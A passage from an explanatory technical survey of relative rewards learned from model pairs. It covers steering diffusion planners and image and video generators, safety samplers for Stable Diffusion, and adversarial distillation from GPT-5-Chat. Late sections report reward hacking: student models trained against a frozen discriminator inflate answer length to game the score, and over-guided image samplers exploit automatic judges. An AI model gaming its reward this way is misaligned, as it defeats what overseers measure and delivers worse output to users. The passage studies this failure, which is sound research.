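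| Steered model | Robot | Unsteered | Learned reward | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original base | HalfCheetah | 30.38 ± 0.38 | 31.65 ± 0.32 | 30.41 ± 0.38 |
| | Hopper | 24.67 ± 0.92 | 27.04 ± 0.90 | 25.12 ± 0.95 |
| | Walker2d | 28.20 ± 0.99 | 38.40 ± 1.02 | 27.98 ± 0.99 |
| | Mean | 27.75 | 32.36 | 27.84 |
| Medium, unseen in fitting | HalfCheetah | 59.41 ± 0.87 | 69.32 ± 0.80 | 70.79 ± 1.92 |
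| | Hopper | 58.80 ± 1.01 | 64.97 ± 1.15 | 59.42 ± 2.23 |
| | Walker2d | 96.12 ± 0.92 | 102.05 ± 1.15 | 96.75 ± 1.91 |
| | Mean | 71.44 | 78.78 | 75.65 |

With the original base models, the learned reward raised the score on all three robots, while the discriminator made almost no difference. Walker2d accounts for about three quarters of the total gain. Nuti and colleagues call all three improvements statistically significant, but the gain on Hopper is borderline if the ± figures are standard errors.

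The results for the medium planner are more surprising, because a relative reward is defined only for its own pair of models. Adding it to a third model is meant to produce that model's probabilities multiplied by the ratio of the expert's probabilities to the base model's. This still helped on every robot, so the learned difference between bad and good running was also useful to a model that started out better. The discriminator beat the relative reward by 1.47 points on HalfCheetah, but that lead is smaller than the spread of the discriminator's own results. Nuti and colleagues also trained new base models on the same kind of data with different random seeds. The old rewards raised these models' mean score from 28.38 to 33.50, about as much as for the original models, so the rewards did not reflect only the quirks of one network.

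The size of the gains depends on tuning. Nuti and colleagues set the guidance scale and the point in denoising at which steering stopped separately for each robot and steering method. If they chose these settings by score, they relied on the true reward to do so. They also tried higher and lower values and describe the results as stable. That is fair for Walker2d, where even the worst setting scored 31.65, but on Hopper the average across settings was 22.32, below the unsteered model's score. Someone without access to the true reward could easily have picked a setting that lowered the Hopper score.

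Steering also left most of the gap to expert performance. Nuti and colleagues do not report how well the expert models performed, but the scores appear to follow D4RL's usual scale, on which a random policy gets 0 and a fully trained agent gets 100. If so, steering closed about 6% of the gap for the original base models and about a quarter for the medium ones. An exact relative reward at the correct strength would have closed all of it. The shortfall could come from errors in the reward's gradient, or from the base model's errors on fast running, which its training data rarely covered.

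### Why a discriminator can steer worse

The discriminator's poor performance needs an explanation, because its ideal output is the same log density ratio that gradient alignment is meant to learn. If both networks were perfect, they would steer generation in the same way.

Gradient alignment gets a training target for every coordinate of a trajectory, while a discriminator gets only one label for the whole trajectory, base or expert. A Walker2d plan covers 32 steps, each with 17 numbers for the robot's state and 6 for its action, so one noisy plan supplies 736 target values. These values come from two trained networks and include their errors, but they estimate the same quantity that guidance uses.

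Another possible cause is saturation. When the two classes are easy to separate, a discriminator can reach almost zero loss with the wrong slope. Suppose the base model's outputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and the expert's follow one with mean 8, both with variance 1. The true log density ratio then has a slope of 8. A discriminator whose output has a slope of 4 and crosses zero at the same point has an average loss below 0.0002, so further training would barely increase the slope. Guidance with this discriminator would move the base's mean to 4 instead of 8. Heavy noise makes the classes overlap and restores the training signal, so the problem should be worst on nearly clean samples. The settings Nuti and colleagues chose are consistent with this explanation, though they did not test it directly. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, they switched off the discriminator for the last 8 and 10 of the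 20 denoising steps, respectively, but switched off the learned reward for only the last step.

A discriminator can estimate probabilities accurately and still have an inaccurate gradient. An error of 0.01 · sin(1000x) never changes a function's value by more than 0.01, but it changes the slope by as much as 10. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, built classifiers with such errors in a 50-dimensional problem with a known answer. As they made the ripples finer and shallower, the KL divergence between the true and predicted label probabilities fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, but the mean squared error of the gradient stayed at about 0.34. When they reduced the ripples' height more slowly, the classifier still became more accurate, but the gradient error rose from about 4 to about 300.

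Sahu and colleagues also proved that if the classifier is as smooth as the true probabilities, better classification leads to better gradients, but slowly. When the KL divergence falls a hundredfold, the upper bound on the squared gradient error falls only tenfold, and no better rate is possible in general. They caution that typical deep networks may not meet all the conditions.

Networks trained in the ordinary way show the problem too. In *Denoising Likelihood Score Matching for Conditional Score-based Data Generation*, Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to tell apart two interlocking crescents of points, for which they could compute the correct gradient. The classifier's gradient was off by an average of about 0.19 with the standard cross-entropy loss, and by 0.05 when they added a loss term that matched gradients. During training on cross-entropy alone, the classification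 loss went down while the gradient error went up. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the combined loss lowered the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 4.10 to 2.25. Matching gradients without any cross-entropy was unstable on real images, so labels do contribute something.

Chao and colleagues used classifiers that predicted what an image showed. In *Improving Discriminator Guidance in Diffusion Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) studied a case much closer to comparing a base model with an expert. They trained a discriminator to tell a diffusion model's images from real ones, then used its gradient to correct the model. Adding a gradient-matching term gave clearly better gradients on toy data, but it made each training step take three to five times as long and improved the Fréchet inception distance by only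 0.01 to 0.03 over the ordinary discriminator on three image collections. The ordinary discriminator had already improved on the unguided model in all three, so a discriminator's gradients can be useful even without the added term.

Verine and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that saturation is the main problem. They proved, for one-dimensional data, that an overfitted discriminator's gradient error is largest when the two distributions overlap heavily and small when they barely overlap. To separate expert and base samples that lie side by side, the network's output has to swing up and down between them, which produces steep, meaningless slopes. When the distributions lie far apart, a smooth function can separate them and high confidence is justified. The base and expert robots behaved very differently, but heavy noise makes their plans overlap, so overfitting could cause harm at high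 noise levels, where saturation does not. Measuring the discriminator's gradient error at each noise level would distinguish the two explanations, but Nuti and colleagues don't report this.

Training a classifier to resist small changes in its input may make its gradients more useful for guidance. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) compared how much the gradients of ordinary and robust classifiers change between noise levels. The ordinary classifier's gradient had an unstable direction and gave little useful guidance, while the robust classifier's gradient changed gradually. Nuti and colleagues compared their method with only one kind of discriminator, so a smoother one might have narrowed the gap.

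Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the maze and robot tests. The closest later work uses a different set-up. *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (2024) uses a diffusion model as the discriminator in imitation learning. In a toy task with a one-dimensional state, the reward from an ordinary discriminator dropped abruptly outside the expert's usual range, while the diffusion-based reward declined gradually and could still guide a learner back from states far outside it. The loop-free method of Chen and colleagues does match gradients, but without a second trained model.

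## Image generators: a reward for harmless images, and a small pair that steers a large model

A reward learned from two image generators is harder to check than one learned for a simulated robot, because pictures have no true reward comparable to the robot's running speed. It may also be more useful, because nobody can write a formula for a harmless or well-composed picture. Nuti and colleagues trained a network on the difference between two image models and used it to score pictures. In 2026, researchers at the University of New South Wales skipped the network and added the difference directly to the output of a third, larger model.

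### Stable Diffusion with a safer sampler

Stable Diffusion is an image generator with 859 million parameters. It denoises a latent, which is a compressed version of a picture, and a decoder turns the clean latent into pixels. Its developers trained it on captioned images from the web without removing the violent and sexual ones. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) changes how the model samples but keeps its weights the same. The result is also known as Safe Stable Diffusion.

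Ordinary Stable Diffusion uses classifier-free guidance. At every step, the network predicts the noise in the latent twice, once with the user's prompt and once without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. The safer sampler adds a prediction for a fixed list of 20 unwanted terms, which starts with "hate" and ends with "cruelty". If n stands for the predicted noise and z for the noisy latent, then

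guided noise = n(z) + s · [n(z, prompt) − n(z) − γ], where γ = μ · [n(z, list) − n(z)].

The number s is the guidance scale. The weight μ is zero for coordinates of the latent that are not moving towards anything on the list, so the correction does not change them. In most settings, the correction starts only after several ordinary steps have set the picture's composition, and then builds up momentum from one step to the next.

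Nuti and colleagues used the ordinary sampler as the base and the safer one as the expert. This expert is no more capable than the base, and its definition of harm comes from a list that people wrote.

If μ were constant, the relative reward would have a simple form. The expert's score minus the base's score would be −sμ times the difference that the list makes to the score. By Bayes's rule, the reward would then be

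ρ(z) = −sμ · log P(list | z) + constant,

so a picture would score higher the less it resembled the list, judged by Stable Diffusion's own associations. The real sampler departs from this. The weight μ switches on and off by coordinate, which can introduce rotation, and momentum makes the correction depend on earlier steps as well as on the current latent. No scalar function can reproduce such a sampler exactly, and a trained network can only approximate it.

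The training data came from I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts that often lead Stable Diffusion to produce disturbing images. Schramowski and colleagues built it by searching a public gallery of generated images with 26 keywords for hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity, then collecting the prompts users had written for the matching images. An automatic text filter rates only 1.5% of these prompts as toxic, so a filter for bad words would miss nearly all of them.

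Nuti and colleagues used the variant of gradient alignment that generates its own data. For every prompt, they did two runs of 50 denoising steps, one led by each model. They worked on latents throughout. Training took 6,000 steps and about 50 minutes on one GPU.

### What the score measured

The learned reward distinguished base images from expert images with over 90% accuracy on held-out data, where guessing would give 50%. It was trained without labels for this task, so the result confirms that matching gradients can yield a useful score for whole images. The accuracy measures how well the score identifies which sampler made an image, not how well it identifies harm.

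Knowing whether an image is harmful often doesn't reveal which sampler made it, because both samplers produce many harmless images. Schramowski and colleagues ran two automatic classifiers on images from all the I2P prompts. The classifiers flagged 39% of ordinary Stable Diffusion's images as inappropriate, compared with 29% for the weakest setting of the safer sampler and 9% for the strongest. Suppose someone guessed each image's source from this flag alone, assigning flagged images to the base and the rest to the expert. At the strongest setting, the guesses would be right for 39% of the base images and 91% of the expert images, or 65% overall. At the weakest setting, they would be right 55% of the time. Even if every flag on the expert's images at the strongest setting were a false alarm, guesses from a perfect harm label would be right only about 66% of the time.

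The reward must therefore use something besides a yes-or-no judgment of harm. It may measure degrees of harm, since the safer sampler also moves harmless images slightly away from the list. It may also pick up traces of the sampler that are unrelated to harm. On ordinary captions, the safer sampler raised the Fréchet inception distance from 14.43 to between 15.81 and 18.76, depending on the setting. Viewers in a separate study rated most of its images as good as the originals or better, so this shift in image statistics was not an obvious loss of quality, but a network could still use it to recognise the sampler.

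Nuti and colleagues also drew batches from the held-out data and decoded the highest- and lowest-scoring image in each. The top images were harmless, while the bottom ones typically showed hateful, violent or otherwise disturbing content. This is better evidence that the reward tracks harm, but it covers only the extremes, and a score that was mostly noise in the middle of its range could give the same result. A stricter test would compare the scores with human ratings of harm, using only images from the base model so that traces left by the sampler could not help separate harmful images from harmless ones.

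### Rewards as an auditing tool

Nuti and colleagues suggest that relative rewards could help people audit models. The biases of two large models trained on different data are often hard to see, and a reward fitted to the pair might reveal them. An auditor could score a large pool of images with little compute and look at those with the highest and lowest scores. This is a sensible way to decide where to look first, and the Stable Diffusion experiment shows that it can find a real difference between two models.

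In that experiment, however, the researchers knew the difference in advance, so they could recognise the low-scoring images as the kind of material that the safer sampler avoids. An auditor without this knowledge would get a ranking with no explanation, and might not notice if it reflected contrast or texture. The ranking would also mix the difference of interest with every other difference between the models, and two models trained on different data differ in far more ways than two samplers that share their weights.

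An audit of this kind would also miss faults that both models share. Schramowski and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of "<country> body" for 50 countries. More than 75% of the images for Japan were explicit nudes, compared with an average of 35%. The safer sampler lowered these figures to 12% and about 9%, but countries with more nudity before still tended to have more afterwards (rank correlation 0.52). Comparing the samplers would reveal the large drop in nudity but not the bias that remained in both.

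### Adding the difference without training a reward

Steering alone does not require a reward network, because a sampler can compute the difference between the two models' scores at each step and add it directly.

Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, did this within a single pair. They took an image model and a version of it tuned by reinforcement learning, and sampled with

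guided score = base score + w · (expert score − base score).

Setting w to 0 gives the base, and setting it to 1 gives the expert. Higher values continue past the expert in the same direction, which in theory has the same effect as dividing the penalty for drifting, β, by w. One expert was tuned to draw legible text. Its base scored 54.3% on text accuracy and 5.40 on an automatic rating of beauty. Tuning raised accuracy to 88.6% but lowered the beauty rating to 5.20, and raising w from 1 to 2.8 continued both changes, to 93.0% and 5.00.

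The difference can also be applied to another model. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Delta Sampling*, used one to carry over adapters, small add-ons that teach an image model a style or a new kind of control. Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, apply the idea to rewards with a method called AlignGraft. They take a small image model and a copy tuned by reinforcement learning, then use the difference between the two to steer a larger model, which supplies most of the skill but has not been tuned for that reward.

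### From scores to flow velocities

AlignGraft works on flow models, close relatives of diffusion models that now generate many images and videos. A flow model mixes a clean sample x with Gaussian noise ε along a straight line:

z = (1 − t) · x + t · ε.

The sample is clean at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. As t grows, z moves at the constant velocity ε − x. Many combinations of x and ε lead to the same z, so the network learns their average velocity, v(z, t). To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise and follows this velocity backwards in small steps until t reaches 0.

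The velocity contains the same information as the score. Adding (1 − t)(ε − x) to z leaves exactly ε, so the average noise in z is z + (1 − t)v. The score is this average noise divided by −t:

score(z, t) = −[z + (1 − t) · v(z, t)] / t.

Xie and colleagues aim for a distribution in which the large model keeps its own habits but favours whatever tuning made more likely in the small one:

target(x) ∝ large(x) · [tuned(x) / untuned(x)]^w.

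The symbol ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor". The bracket is the density ratio of the small pair, and w sets how strongly it counts. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient turns the product into a sum:

target score = large score + w · (tuned score − untuned score).

The next step is to use the same rule at every noise level. Substituting the formula for the score gives

−[z + (1 − t)v*] / t = −[z + (1 − t)v_large] / t − w · (1 − t)(v_tuned − v_untuned) / t.

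Multiplying by −t, subtracting z and dividing by 1 − t leaves

v* = v_large + w · (v_tuned − v_untuned).

All the factors that depend on the noise level cancel, so w can stay the same from start to finish. The algorithm is short:

1. Draw a sample of pure noise.
2. Give this sample and the prompt to all three models and compute their velocities.
3. Subtract the untuned small model's velocity from the tuned one's, multiply by w, and add the result to the large model's velocity.
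4. Take one ordinary sampling step with the combined velocity.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the sample is clean, then decode it.

All three models must share a latent space and a noising process, because otherwise their velocities would not be comparable. In practice, they come from the same model family. The rule also passes two simple checks. If tuning did not change the small model, the large model's output stays the same. If the "large" model is the untuned small one and w is 1, the sampler reproduces the tuned small model exactly.

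### Results for images and video

Xie and colleagues tested three model families. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, a pair with 2.5 billion parameters steered a model with 8 billion. In FLUX, the pair and the steered model, FLUX.1-Krea, were the same size but were trained differently. In the video family Wan, a pair with 1.3 billion parameters steered a model with 14 billion.

GenEval checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. HPS and MPS are networks that predict human preferences. The pair in the first row learned from PickScore, another preference predictor, so HPS is a measure that was not used to train that pair.

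| Family and measure | w | Small untuned | Small tuned | Steered model before | Steered model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, HPS | 3 | 0.3003 | 0.3318 | 0.3072 | 0.3360 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, GenEval | 2 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| FLUX, HPS | 1 | 0.3087 | 0.3463 | 0.3051 | 0.3314 |
| Wan, HPS | 1 | 0.2235 | 0.2778 | 0.2292 | 0.2839 |
| Wan, MPS | 1 | 0.087 | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.112 |

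Steering helped in every row. On GenEval, the gains were largest where the large model had been weak. Its accuracy on objects' relative positions rose from 0.28 to 0.91, and on counting from 0.67 to 0.84. Its accuracy on colours, already 0.84, rose only to 0.87. FLUX.1-Krea gained 70% as much as the small pair had gained from tuning. This suggests that the difference between the small models is less effective at steering a large model whose training history diverges from theirs, though one example is not enough to establish this.

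Most strikingly, the steered model sometimes outscored the tuned model that guided it. With both Wan pairs, it did so on all eight measures, including measures that neither pair was trained on. Motion ratings also improved slightly, so the prettier frames did not come with worse movement. With the PickScore pair, the large Stable Diffusion model scored higher than the small tuned one on three of four preference measures.

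That last comparison somewhat favours the large model, because it had a guidance strength of 3 while the small tuned model ran at its normal strength. Jin and colleagues had already shown that stronger guidance improves the tuned version of the same 2.5-billion-parameter model, raising its PickScore from 23.29 to 23.58 at w = 2.2. Some of the large model's lead may therefore come from stronger guidance rather than its size. The Wan results do not have this problem, since w was 1.

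On GenEval, the small tuned model still scored higher than the steered large model, 0.93 to 0.90. Someone who cared only about composition could use the small model alone and save most of the computation. AlignGraft is attractive when the large model's other qualities matter too. The main comparison leaves out a large model tuned directly with the same reward, so the results do not show how much quality is lost by steering the large model instead of tuning it.

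The extra computation from steering depends on the models' sizes. Each step needs one pass through the large model and one through each model in the small pair, with no backward passes and no calls to the original reward. If computation is proportional to the number of parameters, steering adds about 60% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 19% for Wan. For FLUX, where all three models are the same size, it triples the computation. Xie and colleagues call the overhead small, which is fair only when the pair is much smaller than the model it steers.

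### How far the strength can go

Xie and colleagues varied w from 0.5 to 8 on Stable Diffusion 3.5, stopping at 5 for GenEval. The preference and composition scores rose to a broad peak, mostly between w = 2 and w = 4, then fell. The text-drawing score levelled off. Every measure except GenEval peaked above the small tuned model's score.

Too much guidance spoiled the pictures in ways that depended on the reward. The PickScore pair produced oversaturated colours, and the GenEval pair put objects on plain white backgrounds. The text pair eventually distorted the letters it was meant to improve. Xie and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking, and the first two failures look like shortcuts that an automatic judge might overrate.

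Reward hacking cannot be the whole explanation. An appendix says the measured reward keeps rising while the pictures get worse, but the measured preference and composition scores start to fall. A sampler that was exploiting a judge would keep raising that judge's score. The falling scores suggest that the sampler has reached noisy images that were rare in the small models' training, where the difference between the models' velocities no longer means much.

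### Is the transfer exact?

Xie and colleagues describe the transfer as exact. They prove that multiplying the large model's distribution of noisy samples by the pair's density ratio, raised to the power w, changes the velocity by exactly w · (v_tuned − v_untuned). The proof is correct, but it reweights the distribution separately at each noise level. To produce clean images from the target distribution, the sampler would have to follow the target with noise added, which generally differs from these reweighted distributions.

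To see the difference, write E_m[· | z] for the average over the clean samples that could have led to z under model m. Adding noise to the target gives a distribution proportional to

large_t(z) · E_large[(tuned(x)/untuned(x))^w | z].

AlignGraft instead uses

large_t(z) · (E_untuned[tuned(x)/untuned(x) | z])^w.

The steering term from the small pair differs from the correct one in two ways. It averages over the small model's guesses about the finished image instead of the large model's, and it raises the average to the power w instead of averaging the powers. The two terms always agree if the large model is the untuned small model and w is 1, but otherwise they agree only in special cases.

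A one-dimensional example shows how big the error can be. Suppose the small model produces N(0, 1) before tuning and N(1, 1) after, and the large model produces the narrower N(0, 0.25). For w = 1, the target is then N(0.25, 0.25). At t = 0.5, the small pair adds 1 to the large model's score, which is 2.5 times the correct addition of 0.4. This ratio approaches four near pure noise. Following the combined velocity from noise to a clean sample gives the right variance but a mean of about 0.60 instead of 0.25.

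In this example, a smaller w would correct the mean. But real images have many dimensions, and the large model may be more precise than the small one in some and more varied in others. The push would then be too strong in some dimensions and too weak in others, and no single w could correct both.

This problem affects any method that adds scores. *Diffusion Generative Modelling for Divide-and-Conquer MCMC* (2024) explains that multiplying distributions and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise first, even for Gaussians. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) makes the same point about classifier-free guidance, which all three of AlignGraft's models already use. One remedy is to make extra random moves at each noise level, designed so that the samples settle into the intended distribution before the noise drops further. *MCMC-Correction of Score-Based Diffusion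 Models for Model Composition* (2023) shows in two dimensions that such moves recover a product of distributions where adding scores alone fails. Its experiments used ten moves per noise level, which would greatly increase the computation needed to run a large image model.

Xie and colleagues also prove that, if the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, every step is exactly the tilted version of the large model's step. The result does not extend to whole runs, because each tilted step has its own normalising constant, which depends on the current sample. The product of the steps therefore need not give the target distribution. Their experiments also used a sampler that adds no fresh noise, which this part of the proof covers only as a limiting case.

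Xie and colleagues concede that tilting each noise level separately is an approximation, as classifier-free guidance is, and that they use the small model's expectations about the finished image in place of the large model's. They consider this substitution valid where the models produce similar samples. The Wan pairs raise a further difficulty because their developers tuned them without a KL penalty and relied on stopping early. Xie and colleagues therefore treat the velocity difference for Wan as a direction of improvement, not as a calibrated reward.

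A similar reservation applies to the Stable Diffusion and FLUX pairs, which their developers tuned with variants of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several outputs for the same prompt. Jin and colleagues note that the best model under GRPO does not have the exponential form that links a density ratio to the training reward. Each pair still has a density ratio, but it is not simply the original reward divided by β.

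In a small test of their own method, Jin and colleagues found that samples closely matched the predicted distribution at several values of w. The test was easy, with one-dimensional data, a linear reward with a gentle slope, and no change of model. The evidence that AlignGraft's transfer works comes from the image and video scores, while the mathematics mainly explains why adding the difference between velocities is reasonable.

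### A trained reward or the difference itself

A trained reward network scores a finished image with a single number in one pass. It can rank images from any source that uses the same latent space, pick the best of many candidates, or provide the training signal for another model. It is small and fast, and after training it no longer needs the two models it was learned from. However, it fits the difference between those models imperfectly, because it discards any rotation in the difference and may miss details that 6,000 training steps were too few to capture.

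Using the difference directly avoids this error and the training run. It also keeps the rotation, so AlignGraft can reproduce the tuned small model exactly in the simplest case, which a reward network generally cannot do. But the errors of both small models directly affect the image, and all three models have to run at every step. The difference is also a direction rather than a score, so comparing two finished images would require adding up the differences along a path between them, which takes many passes through both small models.

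For steering, the direct difference is better when the pair is small and the user wants to change rewards or strengths often. A user who generates many images with one fixed setting could instead train the large model to imitate its own steered output, as Xie and colleagues mention, and then run that model alone. For ranking and auditing, a trained reward is much more practical, provided someone first checks that it measures more than which model made the image.

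## A discriminator as the reward: GPT-5-Chat against smaller models

OpenAI's customers receive GPT-5-Chat's answers but not the probabilities behind them, so they cannot compute a log density ratio directly. They can still estimate the ratio by training a classifier, or discriminator, on samples. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a discriminator as a reward to make smaller models behave like GPT-5-Chat. Their method, developed at Microsoft Research, is called Generative Adversarial Distillation.

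In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from a larger one (the teacher). Here the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, is the expert, and the current student is the base model. The base model therefore changes with every training step, whereas in the diffusion experiments it was fixed.

The usual way to learn from text alone is to fine-tune the student on the expert's answers. This is behavioural cloning applied to language, so the student's own mistakes can lead it into text unlike anything it was trained on. A discriminator, by contrast, can score the student's own answers.

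### How the training works

The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with one extra layer, called a scalar head, that turns the network's internal state at the last token into a single number. It reads a prompt together with an answer and outputs a score D. Its training pairs consist of the expert's answer and the student's answer to the same prompt, and its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with the expert always the winner:

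loss = −log σ(D(expert's answer) − D(student's answer)).

When the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. When the expert's answer leads by two points, it is 0.13.

The student learns through GRPO, the method that compares several outputs for the same prompt. For each prompt it writes eight answers, and training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative:

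advantage = (score − average score of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight.

Subtracting the average removes the unknown constant that a log density ratio has for each prompt.

The full procedure is:

1. Collect one answer from the expert for every prompt and store it.
2. Warm up both networks with one pass through the data. Fine-tune the student on the expert's answers, and train the discriminator to score those answers above the student's.
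3. Let the student write eight new answers to each prompt in a batch.
4. Score them with the discriminator and update the student with GRPO.
5. Pair each of the eight answers with the expert's answer and update the discriminator.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for two more passes through the data.

Steps 3 to 5 use the same alternation that Ho and Ermon used for simulated robots. Only the first step requires the expert.

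### Results with GPT-5-Chat as the expert

Ye and colleagues took about 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and held back 500 for testing. The students were three Qwen2.5 models and two Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Training the largest took about 30 hours on 16 H100 graphics processors.

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was the judge. It wrote a reference answer to each test prompt, then graded both that answer and the student's from 1 to 10. The reported score is the student's grade as a percentage of the two grades combined, so 50 means the student matched GPT-4o.

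| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on expert's answers | Trained with discriminator | Average tokens, before → with discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 339 → 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 345 → 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 322 → 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 334 → 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 329 → 395 |
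| GPT-5-Chat | 51.7 | | | 329 |

Training with the discriminator beat fine-tuning for every student, and its advantage was clearer on three sets of questions from other sources. On Dolly, a set of 500 instructions, fine-tuning lowered the scores of all three Qwen students, while the discriminator raised them. The fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter student also shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat than the discriminator-trained one, yet scored lower. It apparently learned more of GPT-5-Chat's phrasing than of the qualities the judge scored highly.

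People agreed with the judge about which training method was better. Ye and colleagues asked annotators to compare answers from three of the students with answers from the same models before training and after fine-tuning. In almost all comparisons, the discriminator-trained student won more than half the time and lost less than 30%. The annotators did not compare any student with GPT-5-Chat, so the claim that the 14-billion-parameter student became comparable to its teacher depends on GPT-4o's judgments.

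Without the student's warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 50.8 to 49.7, probably because the discriminator could tell the two sources apart too easily. Without the discriminator's warm-up, it fell to 49.0, slightly below plain fine-tuning. For the 3-billion-parameter student, replacing a 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered the score from 48.9 to 47.8.

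Replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier lowered the same student's score from 48.9 to 47.9. The log density ratio minimizes both losses, but cross-entropy also requires the network to get the ratio's absolute level right for every prompt. GRPO subtracts that level, so some of the network's capacity may be used to learn something that training never uses.

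### What the judge's scores can show

The judge barely distinguished between the strongest models. If the reference answer gets 8 out of 10, a score of 50.0 corresponds to a grade of 8.0, GPT-5-Chat's 51.7 to about 8.6, and the trained student's 52.1 to about 8.7. On Vicuna, a set of 80 questions, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 50.0 before training and GPT-5-Chat scored 49.9. Because these scores were nearly equal before training, the judge's Vicuna scores cannot show that training closed a gap between the two models.

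Length may explain part of the gain. GPT-4o was instructed to reward detail, and every discriminator-trained student wrote longer answers than GPT-5-Chat on every test set. Ye and colleagues say the students kept their original answer lengths, which is roughly right for Vicuna but not for the LMSYS prompts in the table. For each model, they reported the saved version with the highest GPT-4o score among those of acceptable length. Choosing the best of dozens of versions makes the scores somewhat optimistic, though they chose the fine-tuned models the same way.

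In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the training with a shorter adversarial phase and other judges. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, training with the discriminator raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's score from 45.8 to 48.4, closing about half of the gap to GPT-5-Chat's 51.2. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the same student's score rose from 54.8 to 56.4, closing only about 15% of the gap to GPT-5-Chat's 66.1.

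Results were weaker on tests with checkable answers. On Math500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student solved 46.4% before training, 39.8% after fine-tuning and 44.0% after discriminator training. Only 3.4% of the training prompts were about mathematics. Discriminator training reduced accuracy less than fine-tuning did, but making the student's answers more like GPT-5-Chat's still did not make them correct more often.

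### What happened when the discriminator stayed fixed

Ye and colleagues tested whether the discriminator needed continual updates by fitting the reward only once. They fine-tuned the student for one pass through the data and froze it, then trained the discriminator for two passes on the frozen student's answers. Finally, they froze the discriminator and used it as the reward to train the student further.

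After about 300 steps, the student was hacking the reward by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, about four times the expert's average and close to the 1,536-token limit. The continually updated discriminator remained stable throughout its run and prevented this runaway growth, but the students it trained still wrote answers up to a third longer than GPT-5-Chat's on the LMSYS prompts.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, found the same failure in a system simple enough to inspect. GPT-5.1 supplied the expert answers, some written for adults and some for children, and the student was a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B. The discriminator was a logistic classifier that used only eight features of each answer: grades for helpfulness and harmlessness, five numbers describing its topics, and its length. The fitted weights on length were positive for both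 audiences, so the classifier generally rated longer answers as more like the expert's.

With the discriminator frozen, the student's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the expert's averaged 532. The discriminator was meant to recognise the expert's answers, but it eventually scored the student's higher in about 92% of pairs. When Wiliński and colleagues refitted it during training, the student's answers stayed near 648 tokens. A separate model compared the student's answers with the original Qwen model's and judged the student's better in 85.8% of decided comparisons with refitting and 58.1% without.

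With length removed from the features, the frozen discriminator did almost as well as the refitted one (83.7% against 84.6%). A fixed reward can therefore work if the student cannot easily push one of the reward's inputs far beyond the range seen in training. Such an input can be removed when the discriminator uses eight named features, but not when it is a network that reads the whole text.

The frozen reward fails partly because the discriminator was never trained on the strange answers that the student later produced. Ye and colleagues had trained it to compare GPT-5-Chat's answers with a fine-tuned student's answers of similar length, so nothing in its training data showed that 1,300 tokens was too many.

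Even a perfect frozen reward would have been risky with the usual settings. Training on a log density ratio leads exactly to the expert only if the KL penalty has a weight of β = 1, and Ye and colleagues list a weight of 0.001. In the earlier example of two Gaussians, if the student is now N(0, 1) and the expert is N(2, 1), the log density ratio has a slope of 2 everywhere. With β = 1 the best trained model has a mean of 2, like the expert, but with β = 0.001 it has a mean of 2,000. GRPO rescales the rewards, so 2,000 is not a prediction, but a penalty this weak could not keep the student close to the expert.

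Updating the discriminator corrects this. When the student's mean has moved to m, the new log density ratio has a slope of 2 − m. The reward's slope therefore shrinks as the student approaches the expert, reaches zero when m is 2, and turns negative if the student overshoots, which moves the mean back toward 2.

A reward fit once to a fixed pair of models therefore needs either a strong KL penalty or an application where samples stay similar to those it was fit on. In the maze experiments, a fixed reward mostly worked even for agents trained from scratch, but that reward peaked near the goal, and walls limited where an agent could go. In the robot tests, the fixed discriminator only steered a base model's plans, which stayed close to ordinary behaviour.

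Choosing among finished answers is another relatively safe use. Wiliński and colleagues used fixed discriminators to pick the best of 16 answers from GPT-OSS-20B, and the chosen answer beat a randomly chosen alternative in 58.2% of decided comparisons. The same discriminators ranked an expert answer above a GPT-OSS answer 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. The gain from choosing among the 16 answers is modest by comparison, since ranking answers from the same model is harder than recognising which model wrote an answer.

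### Why the reward changes with the student

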